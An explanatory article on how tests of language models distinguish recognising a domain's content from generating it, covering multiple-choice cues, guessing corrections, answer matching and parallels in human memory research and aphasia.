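# Recognising versus generating a domain's content: what tests of language models show about stored knowledge

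## What do recognising and generating mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and afterwards it can answer questions, translate or draft an essay. Researchers use two broad kinds of test to find out what it has learnt about a domain, which is any body of material with its own facts, forms or procedures, such as virology or sonnets. In recognition, the test supplies some content and the model judges it, by labelling it, verifying it, choosing it from a list or scoring it above alternatives. In generation, the model has to produce content that the prompt (the text it receives) does not supply. The two kinds of test often give different results for the same domain, and models often do better at recognition, though not always.

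In one example from *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model "When were the Azores discovered?" and it wrote "Around 1427", which matches the answer key. They then pruned the model, deleting some of its internal numbers to reduce the computation it needs, and asked again. It wrote "the 15th century", which counts as wrong under their grading, though it is more vague than false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model still chose the right date when they offered it alongside three wrong ones.

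A question that a model gets right with options and wrong without them is a recognition-only item. The right choice doesn't by itself show that the model stored the answer, since the model may have got there by elimination, by luck or by some shortcut in the wording of the options. In the Azores case there is some evidence that the date was still stored, because the same model wrote it before the pruning, but usually there is no earlier answer to compare. The wrong answer without options is also ambiguous. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that cannot name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis). The model may store nothing that connects the band with the club, which would be a storage failure, or it may store the connection but fail to retrieve it for this particular question, which would be an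 access failure.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the pruning study, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At every step, a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeating a question can produce different answers. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next position.

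The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question q and an answer a made of the tokens a₁, a₂, … aₙ:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding does not always find the answer that maximises this product. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, two endings each have probability 0.5, so each full answer has probability 0.30. After Y, one ending has probability 0.9, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks X and so misses the most likely answer. This happens in practice, but it seems to lower accuracy only slightly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models and kept the one with the highest whole-answer probability. Average accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding.

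Whether a model generates the right answer often depends on the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue with greedy decoding. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token made every model worse. Because the cue gives away part of the answer, a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the rest. Sok and colleagues accept this and call such errors "cue-recoverable" pending further tests.

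The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Stored knowledge means information held in the weights. Listing the right answer among the options puts it in the prompt. Wen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.9% when the model had to write an answer without any options, 42.2% with three wrong options in the prompt, and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. When they listed the right answer beside the three wrong ones, accuracy rose to 75.8%, so the list helped only when it contained the answer. It is harder to tell how much of that rise comes from the weights, because choosing the right option still depends on them, but a blind guess now succeeds one time in four.

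### One model in two roles

Like a language model, a formal grammar (a set of rules that defines a language) can both generate and recognise: the same rules can be used to build sentences or to check whether a given sentence obeys them. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, argues that generating can be as hard as checking, or harder, when the output must express a particular meaning or keep to a particular form. The common view that generating is easier holds only for applying rules at random, which is trivial but not useful. Similarly, any language model can produce a date, but it is harder to produce the date on which the Azores were discovered.

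A language model recognises and generates using the same weights and the same operation, predicting the next token. Only the prompt and the probabilities the researcher reads differ. To test generation, the researcher asks a question q and looks at the model's answer, or at P(a | q), the probability the model assigns to a particular answer a. To test recognition, the researcher can put a proposed answer in the prompt, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "True". Gekhman and colleagues call these probabilities production-oriented and verification-oriented scores, and the two can disagree.

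The two tasks also differ in their possible outputs. An open answer can be any sequence of tokens of any length. In a multiple-choice question, the model can only shift probability among a fixed set of options, as *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) sets out formally.

### The tasks

Most experiments use one of seven tasks. The guessing rates below assume no knowledge whatever and no hints in the wording.

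| Task | Kind | Example | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Recognition | "Is this passage in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic?" | One divided by the number of labels |
| Yes/no verification | Recognition | "Is it true that explorers found the Azores around 1427?" | 50%, if half the statements are false |
| Multiple choice | Recognition | The question with four dates, one of which the model names | 25% |
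| Likelihood scoring | Recognition | The question, after which researchers compare the probabilities of four dates | 25% |
| Cloze test | Generation | "Explorers found the Azores around ___" | Near zero |
| Short answer | Generation | "When were the Azores discovered?" | Near zero, unless few answers are plausible |
| Long text | Generation | "Write a history of the Azores" | No fixed rate |

A task tests recognition if the prompt or the scoring supplies the content, and generation if the model has to produce it. A model that reads "Around 1427" in a list and then writes it out in full has recognised the answer, even though it has generated text. Likelihood scoring also tests recognition, even when the options do not appear in the prompt, because the researcher supplies them afterwards as candidates to score.

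A yes/no verification test needs false statements as well as true ones, because otherwise a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks. How hard the test is depends heavily on which false statements it uses. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London".

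Generation tasks also vary in how much help they give. A cloze test removes the target from a passage and has the model complete it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a different paper from that of Sok and colleagues, despite the title), trace this approach to a 2019 study that treated language models as knowledge bases. Calderon and colleagues use a version that gives the model a lot of context. They supply the text of a Wikipedia article up to the missing name and let the model continue, reasoning that it is most likely to produce a stored fact in a context like the one in which it learnt it. A bare question about the same fact offers far fewer cues, so a model can pass one generation test and fail another on a single fact.

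*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that removing the answer options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, lowered the mean accuracy of 11 models from 66% to 51%, and the best accuracy from 91% to 77%. Guessing could explain most of the fall in the mean, since models that can produce 51% of the answers and choose blindly on the rest would score about 63%. The same calculation for the best score gives 83%, well short of 91%, so blind guessing alone would not explain that fall.

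### Four answers and several verdicts

Suppose a question has four plausible answers, A to D, each a single token, and only B is right. A model assigns a probability of 0.40 to A, 0.35 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.10 to D.

Greedy decoding returns the wrong answer, A, every time, so the model fails an ordinary short-answer test. If we draw ten samples instead, each one misses the correct answer, B, with probability 0.65. All ten miss it with probability 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, so B appears at least once about 98.7% of the time. However, someone with the answer key still has to pick B out of the ten. Without a key, the natural rule is to take the most frequent answer, which will be A given enough samples.

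In a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. If the options are B, C, D and an option the model gives a very low probability, B scores highest and the model passes. If the test writer includes A instead of the improbable option, A scores highest and the model fails. The model is the same in both versions, and only one distractor (a wrong option) differs. Gekhman and colleagues propose a graded measure, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, which here is two out of three. These four numbers don't determine the result of the yes/no test, because the probability of "True" after a proposed answer comes from another prompt.

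So whether this model "has" the answer depends on the test. Whether a probability of 0.35 on B is good evidence that the model has stored something about B depends on how it answers other questions. If the question asks for a footballer's country, and the model gives Japan about 0.35 for anyone with a Japanese-sounding name, then the number reflects a general association between such names and Japan, and is poor evidence of a stored fact about this footballer.

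Real models do sometimes rank the right answer second or third. For the Azores question, the first token of "Around 1427" still ranked third after the pruning. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) compared the internal states of four open models with the typical state for each candidate answer, at the layer where the answer first becomes readable. When a model failed the open question but could pick the right option, the right answer's typical state was usually the nearest or second nearest (a median rank of 1 to 2, depending on the model). The median rank was 4 to 8 for the other errors.

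Real cases can also be much more lopsided than the invented one. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. When generating an answer, the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. When they asked the same model whether each answer was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored 0.980, but "BMW Group" also scored 0.980 and "BMW" scored 0.941. Because the model rated two wrong answers about as highly as the right one, the high score for "Volvo Buses" doesn't show that the model knew the answer.

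Ruscio and Thompson conclude from such disagreements that any explanation of the gap between recognising and generating is as ambiguous as the recognition test behind it, because reasonable tests produce different sets of facts that count as available to a model. They prefer to measure something narrower inside the model rather than ask what it knows. Other researchers still ask what a model knows, but they define stored knowledge in competing ways, each tied to its own test.

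### Facts, computations and taste

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" when a model checks answers better than it produces them. Davidson and colleagues argue that the term covers at least three different things. The factual gap is the one in the examples so far, where a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". The computational gap arises because checking a solution can be easier than finding it. Multiplying 61 by 53 confirms that the result is 3,233, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes some searching. (Davidson and colleagues write that generating is "provably" harder for many problems, referring to the P versus NP question in computer science. This claim is too strong, because that question is still open.) The aesthetic gap concerns work that someone can judge but could not make, as when a reader sees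 the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but cannot write like that.

The factual gap offers the best evidence of the three about storage. A model that confirms the factors of 3,233 may have done the multiplication, in which case its success doesn't show whether the factors were in its weights. Aesthetic judgement has no agreed answer key, and it presumably draws on training text too scattered to trace. A fact such as the capital of France has a definite answer, and researchers can sometimes trace it to particular sentences in the training data. Davidson and colleagues invent their facts, for example that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. This claim could not have been in a model's training data before they trained the model on ten paraphrases of it. They left the test questions out of the training, so later success on those questions can be traced to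 the paraphrases.

Even a factual question may not test only what a model has stored. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a model that knows something about Portuguese voyages could narrow down the date for the Azores without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch such reasoning off when they test for storage. Other tasks in a domain require more than facts. Writing a sonnet takes some knowledge of the form, some counting of syllables and a good deal of taste, so a score on that task mixes all three gaps.

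## How much knowledge does a correct multiple-choice answer require?

One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so choosing one of four options takes two bits, and naming one of 100,000 entities takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) also measures models' uncertainty in bits. With four options, the maximum is two bits, reached when a model gives each option a probability of 25%.

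A model therefore needs much less knowledge to answer correctly when it is given options. Suppose 100,000 people could be the answer to a question, and all the model has stored about the right one is a property that 1,000 of them share, such as having been a navigator. That property provides about 6.6 of the 16.6 bits needed to identify the person. If the model has to name the person, it can only guess among the navigators and will be right one time in a thousand. If it chooses between the right person and three distractors drawn at random, it will be right more than 98% of the time, because the distractors are rarely navigators. If the test writer picks three other navigators as distractors, the model's accuracy falls to 25%. So a correct choice shows at most that the model could tell the answer apart from those distractors.

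### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options, its expected accuracy is a + (1 − a)/k. Solving for *a* gives the usual correction for guessing:

a = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and the navigator example shows how that can fail. A model that knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question will also score 70%, which the correction will turn into 60%. If a model instead favours one wrong option on the questions it can't answer, it does worse than chance on them. The correction then subtracts more for lucky guesses than the model gained from them, so the corrected score is too low.

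*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuition about machine-learning training, tested four models on versions of its questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. As the number of options rose, each model's accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts (R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because a model that knew none of the answers but could rule out each wrong option half the time would fit the same curve with an R² of about 0.90. Applying the formula to that model would suggest that it knew a quarter of the answers.

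*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measures how much the options add after subtracting the effect of blind guessing, as in the earlier GPQA-Diamond example. We can apply the same method to *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 14 current models on medical exam questions. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. Blind guessing among four options on the questions the models missed would raise the second figure to about 63%, leaving a gap of about 19 points that guessing doesn't explain.

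Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation", a term that presupposes its cause. The options may contain cues unrelated to medicine, but they may also help a model retrieve knowledge it had already stored. In that case, its error on the open question was an access failure.

### Right answers without the question

The most familiar way to reach the right option without knowing the answer is elimination, which still takes some knowledge of the wrong options. In a calculation, a model can also work backwards by trying each option in the equation. Results in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) hint that options help models a lot even in calculations. The paper reports faulty answer keys in 19 of 67 question templates. Removing these raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for models that had to compute the answer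 in code, but by only 2 to 6 points for models that chose from a list. This suggests that models with a list had often picked the answer marked correct even when it was wrong.

The options can also contain cues. The right one may be longer than the rest, more carefully qualified, or the odd one out. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, describe a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and picked the engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

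To find out how common this is, researchers hide the question and show the model only the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models this way on three benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the models beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. The 2025 experiment repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all of them scored well above chance. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone.

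| Benchmark | Model, shown only the options | Blind guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | LLaMA-2 70B, prompted | 25% | 58.5% |
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5, prompted | 25% | 55.7% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 34% |
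| TruthfulQA v2 (truthfulness) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 50% | 83% |

Subtracting these figures from a model's ordinary score does not show how much of that score comes from knowledge. The trained classifier shows that cues exist, but a model that is also given the question may not use them. Without training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Some of the success without the question also depends on real knowledge, because a model can infer the missing question and then answer it. The 2025 team read the models' written reasoning on ARC and found cases where the model had guessed at the question. The guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose correctly, and 9% of the time when it did not. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its choice, although it passed three standard checks.

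A model could also reconstruct a question because the question was in its training data. The 2024 team tested for memorisation by showing models each question with four blank options, or with four copies of the right answer, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. In the newer medical tests, the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its options, but their accuracy remained high on the questions they could not reconstruct. So memorisation doesn't seem to explain the high scores, though a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was absent from the training data.

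### Option order and harder distractors

Models also tend to favour some positions or letters over others. This may have little effect on a benchmark's average, because a model that picks A whenever it doesn't know the answer will still be right on a quarter of those questions if the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) finds that accuracy and sensitivity to order can diverge, and cites an earlier method that removed models' sensitivity to order with essentially no change in accuracy.

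The order of the options matters much more for a claim about a single fact. If a model picks the right date for the Azores when it is option A, but a different date when the right one is option C, the first choice is poor evidence that it recognised anything. An easy safeguard is to ask the question four times, with the right answer in each position once. A model that always picks A fails three of the four, and one that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance of passing all four. However, a model that can eliminate the distractors will pass every time, so reordering the options doesn't replace better distractors.

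Better distractors are hard to write. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using additional wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. This made blind guessing less successful, but the new options introduced their own cues. After correction for guessing, the trained classifier in the table scores about 19% on MMLU and about 34% on MMLU-Pro. HellaSwag has a similar weakness because people wrote its right answers and a model wrote its wrong ones. GoldenSwag is a subset selected to be cleaner, but Chandak and colleagues reached 93% on it without the question, compared with 87% on the original. Raman and colleagues found that harder options did not reliably reduce how much models gained from them, and increased it for some models. Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge have the same problem, and researchers have filtered some of them to remove questions that models can answer from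 the options alone.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to pool the options from many questions. A hundred questions with four options each would give a pool of 400, so each choice would require up to 8.6 bits of information instead of two. The real figure is lower when the question reveals the type of answer, since a question that begins with "when" can only match the dates. Testers can also remove some of the right answers from the pool without telling the model how many, to measure how often it picks an option when the right one is missing.

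### Free answers matched to a reference

The alternative is answer matching, which drops the options. A model answers the open question in its own words, and a second model compares that answer with a reference answer. The second model only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as "NaCl" and "table salt", so it doesn't need knowledge of the subject.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on competition mathematics, where software can check an open answer exactly. They measured how well each method agreed with the software, question by question, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small matching model. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model under test picked the right option on questions it got wrong when given no options. Asking the model to judge each option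 separately scored 0.43, and likelihood scoring 0.07.

One study compared automatic grades with human ones for questions with answers in words, using parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that matched answers against a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and in the strongest of them more than 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

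The change of format also altered the ranking of models. Some open models, such as Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro, fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's models rose. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news questions in both formats. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three models graded the answers, but the six models kept the same order throughout. The two results conflict only partly, because the earlier comparison had 17 models and therefore more close pairs that could swap places.

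Educational testing has faced the same issue for a century. Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a fast and objective replacement for grading essays, and later warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts. Educators call the open alternative a constructed-response question. Whether the two formats measure the same ability depends partly on the purpose of the test. If the students who do best on one format also do best on the other, a school that needs a ranking can use whichever is cheaper. But every student could score 20 points lower on the constructed-response test without changing the ranking. Even a perfect correlation across students would therefore not show whether a student who recognises a particular answer could have produced it. That requires comparing the same items in both formats.

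### What open questions demand besides knowledge

Answer matching agrees well with human graders because it measures what a model generates. It may not measure what the model has stored, since answering an open question can require things that have little to do with knowing the fact. The pruned model that dated the discovery of the Azores to "the 15th century" failed partly because the question didn't specify how precise the answer should be. A list of four years would have shown that a specific year was expected. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because, without the options, they were too vague or had several right answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no such filter, so part of the fall in their medical scores may come from the questions rather than the models.

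Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands also hide what language models can do, and whether they affect weaker models more. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

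In one comparison, models had either to produce an answer or to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The tasks were number puzzles and trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. The gap between choosing and producing the right answer was larger in smaller models on the number puzzles, but the difference between smaller and larger models was not statistically significant on the trick questions, as it was on the puzzles.

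Part of this pattern may come from guessing. Hu and Frank calculated the gap from raw accuracies, using log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A model with no ability would score at chance when choosing an answer and close to zero when producing one, which is a very large difference in log odds. For the smallest model on the trick questions, the gap was infinite. So a large gap in a weak model doesn't by itself show a hidden ability.

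Their other comparison is less open to this objection. Hu and Frank read the probability of a word or sentence directly from the model, and also asked the model for an explicit judgement, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical. Direct measurement generally gave better results. The gap was again larger in smaller models, although for grammar the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.046) and two of the five model families showed little change with size. They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training, and its ability on the number puzzles and word prediction showed earlier with the less demanding test. None of these tasks tests knowledge of facts about a domain such as virology, so the results apply to stored facts only by analogy.

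This comparison built on *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). To test whether a model has learnt that English verbs agree with their subjects, we can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Or we can quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word should come next. The second method also requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions. Across six models and four tasks, measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

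### Do newer models show the same gap?

The models in those two experiments are now old, and newer ones only partly repeat the pattern. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. All 17 models gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. In the smaller models, comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking the model which sentence was better, as in the older work. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking was much more accurate, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, reached 95.3%.

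Pasternak suggests that models seldom write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as outputs and the comparison between them is noisy. To test this, he marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but usually by more for probabilities, and the number of cases in which choosing was significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve. Measuring probabilities directly therefore requires content that the model might plausibly write. This could matter for a domain such as a dialect, which a model may handle well as input but rarely produce.

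*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher scores for prompting than for probabilities, on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". However, it counts every "true" response as accurate, so a model that tends to answer "true" would score well whether or not it drew the inference.

These newer tests concern judgement and probability. Strong models still seem to be better at choosing answers than at producing them. Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models tended to do significantly better on multiple choice than on open questions when they could reason after seeing the options. When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their open answers. In the medical tests of 2026, all 14 models did markedly worse without options, and scores fell most for MedGemma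 4B and 27B, the only medical models tested.

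## What do memory failure and brain damage show about recognising without producing?

People also recognise things that they cannot produce. Psychologists have measured this in healthy people since the 1960s, and neurologists have an even longer record of patients who understand a word or gesture but cannot produce it. In both groups, researchers have tried to determine whether the missing item is lost (a storage failure) or still stored but cannot be retrieved (an access failure).

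### Words on the tip of the tongue

For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" (a kind of boat) and "nepotism". When students felt sure they knew a word but could not think of it, they guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any other words that came to mind. For "sampan", they listed similar-sounding words such as "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong". The researchers then read out the word, and the students marked whether it was the one they had been looking for.

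The students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, the student either accepted the target as the word they were looking for or remembered a different one. In these cases, 57% of their guesses about the first letter were right, as were 57% of their guesses about the number of syllables. Of the words that students listed as similar in meaning, only 8% shared the target's first letter and 20% its number of syllables. So the students had stored part of the word's form, even though they couldn't say it.

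The 57% may be a little too high, because a student who had just guessed "s" might have been more willing to accept "sampan". Students could also have based some guesses on the definition, since a word for an Asian boat probably doesn't sound English. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, repeated the experiment with 56 people and broadly confirmed the result, but accuracy varied greatly between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state. People could even guess some features of words they said they did not know.

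The best evidence that the word was stored is that it often comes back. Alan Brown estimated in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991) that people have the experience about once a week and find the word before it ends about half the time. Nobody has taught them the word in the meantime, so they had it stored but couldn't access it. People who miss a general-knowledge question are also more likely to recall the answer if they are told its first letter than if they are told a wrong letter or none. But the first letter gives away part of the answer, as the first token does when a language model is given it.

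### The feeling of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether people can tell which answers they have stored but cannot recall. He asked them general-knowledge questions, had them predict whether they would recognise the answers they could not recall, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. The predictions were fairly accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Hart took this as a sign that the feeling of knowing an answer tracks what is in memory.

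Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, used a similar method and reported how often people recognised answers they had failed to recall. In their first experiment, 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21. On a four-option test of some of the missed questions, they chose the right answer 49% of the time, or 32% after the usual correction for guessing. These students therefore also had many recognition-only items, although Nelson and colleagues point out that students can sometimes find the right answer by eliminating distractors.

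The students also ranked the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. The rankings predicted the results only weakly, with an average correlation (gamma) of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This means that in about 65% of pairs of questions that differed in both rank and result, the student got the higher-ranked question right.

To avoid distractors altogether, Nelson and colleagues flashed the correct answer on a screen, a few thousandths of a second longer each time, until the student could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes for answers they felt they knew, but the relationship was weaker still (−0.16). In a second experiment, these feelings also predicted how well people relearned the answers. Earlier work had found relearning to be a more sensitive test of memory than recognition, so someone who cannot pick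 an answer from a list may still have stored part of it and find it easier to learn again.

The feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind, not directly on what is stored. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted questions by how often they brought some answer to mind and how often that answer was right. People felt more confident about questions that brought more to mind, whether or not they later recognised the right answer. The feeling was therefore a good guide when what came to mind was usually correct, but it could mislead people when it was not. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* likewise describes the tip-of-the-tongue feeling as a guess about memory based on whatever information the person can reach.

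### A letter that people can read but not write

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, people usually know the word and have lost hold of it for a while. A printed letter provides a different kind of example, in which people read something every day without having learnt what it looks like. The lowercase g has two common forms. Most people write the opentail g, a circle with a hook below it, but most books use the looptail g, which has two closed loops. In library samples, the looptail form appeared in 74% of children's picture books, 89% of chapter books and 97% of books for adults, according to Snopes' *Do Most People Struggle To Recognize the Lowercase Letter 'G'?*

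Wong, Wadee and colleagues (2018) asked 38 adults which letters have two lowercase printed forms. Only two mentioned g, and only one of them could write both forms. In a second experiment (Medical Xpress, 2018), 16 people read a paragraph containing 14 looptail gs and said aloud each word that had a g in it. They then had to write the g they had just seen. Half wrote the opentail form. The other half tried to write a looptail g, and one succeeded.

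The results so far look like recognition without production, but most participants in the third experiment also failed at recognition. The researchers showed 25 people four versions of the looptail g and asked them to choose the correct one. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2018) reports that 18 chose wrongly. The other seven make up 28% of the group, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing.

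Whether people can recognise a looptail g therefore depends on what they have to tell it apart from. A rough idea of its shape is enough to read the word "dog", because the reader only has to distinguish the g from other letters. Writing the letter, or picking it out from three near copies, requires knowing which way each part faces. The adults had stored enough to read fluently but not enough for the other two tasks, so their failure to write the letter was mostly a failure of storage.

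The researchers suggest that we learn the shapes of letters partly by writing them, and nobody writes the looptail g. This may not be the whole explanation. Discover reports that people did much better with the printed a, which also differs from the form many people write by hand. Most could write it, and everyone picked the correct version.

### Names that patients understand but cannot say

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people with aphasia have anomia, or difficulty finding names for things. They may be unable to name a picture because they no longer know what it shows, or because they know but cannot find the word.

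*A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* describes eight people with acquired anomia who correctly named between 21% and 81% of a set of pictures, averaging 54%. Many of their errors suggest that they understood what they saw. For the patient who named 81%, three in five errors were definitions or paraphrases. For the patient who named 21%, 45% of the errors were attempts that sounded close to the word.

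To find out whether these people still know what a word means, researchers have to test understanding separately, preferably with the same items. In *Where Do Semantic Errors Come From?*, Caramazza and Hillis (1990) tested a patient known as RGB this way. He named only about two thirds of the pictures correctly, and often gave a related word instead. But when he saw a picture and heard a word, he could always tell whether they matched, even when the wrong word was close in meaning. Another patient, KE, made similar mistakes at about the same rate when naming pictures and when matching them to words. RGB seems to have still understood these words, while KE's understanding of them had probably been damaged.

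The choice of wrong words matters as much here as in a multiple-choice test for a language model. Howard and Orchard-Lisle (1984), in *On the Origin of Semantic Errors in Naming*, tested a woman known as JCU who could name very few pictures without help. She easily rejected unrelated names but accepted many close in meaning, such as "lion" for a tiger. If they had used only unrelated names, they would have thought her understanding was fine. Hearing the first sound of the right word often helped her say it, but hearing the first sound of a related word could lead her to say that word instead.

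A patient who completely fails to say a word may still have its form stored. *Apraxia phenotypes and frontotemporal lobar degeneration* describes a man with a degenerative brain disease who could not say "cat" when he saw one but could spell it aloud as "c-a-t", so he still had the name stored.

### Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

In the textbook account of aphasia, which is older than any of these cases, people with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, often leaving out grammatical words and endings, but seem to understand well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly. If this account were accurate, the two conditions would show that producing and understanding language can each fail without the other.

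However, people with Broca's aphasia often understand less than they seem to. Caramazza and Zurif (1976) found that patients could interpret a sentence such as "The apple that the boy is eating is red", where common sense shows who is doing what. They struggled when either person could have been doing the action, as in "The boy that the girl is chasing is tall". In ordinary conversation, general knowledge often makes up for this difficulty with grammar, so it is easy to miss.

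But this doesn't mean that they have lost their knowledge of grammar. Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran (1983) asked four patients with this kind of speech to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The patients did well, even on types of sentence that they could neither produce nor reliably understand. This is a kind of recognition without production, but judging a sentence correctly requires less than producing or understanding it, because a patient can reject a sentence just by noticing that something is wrong with it.

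People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently despite poor comprehension, but *Naming abilities*, a review of research on aphasia, notes that they often use wrong or invented words. The condition therefore doesn't show that people can produce meaningful language without understanding it.

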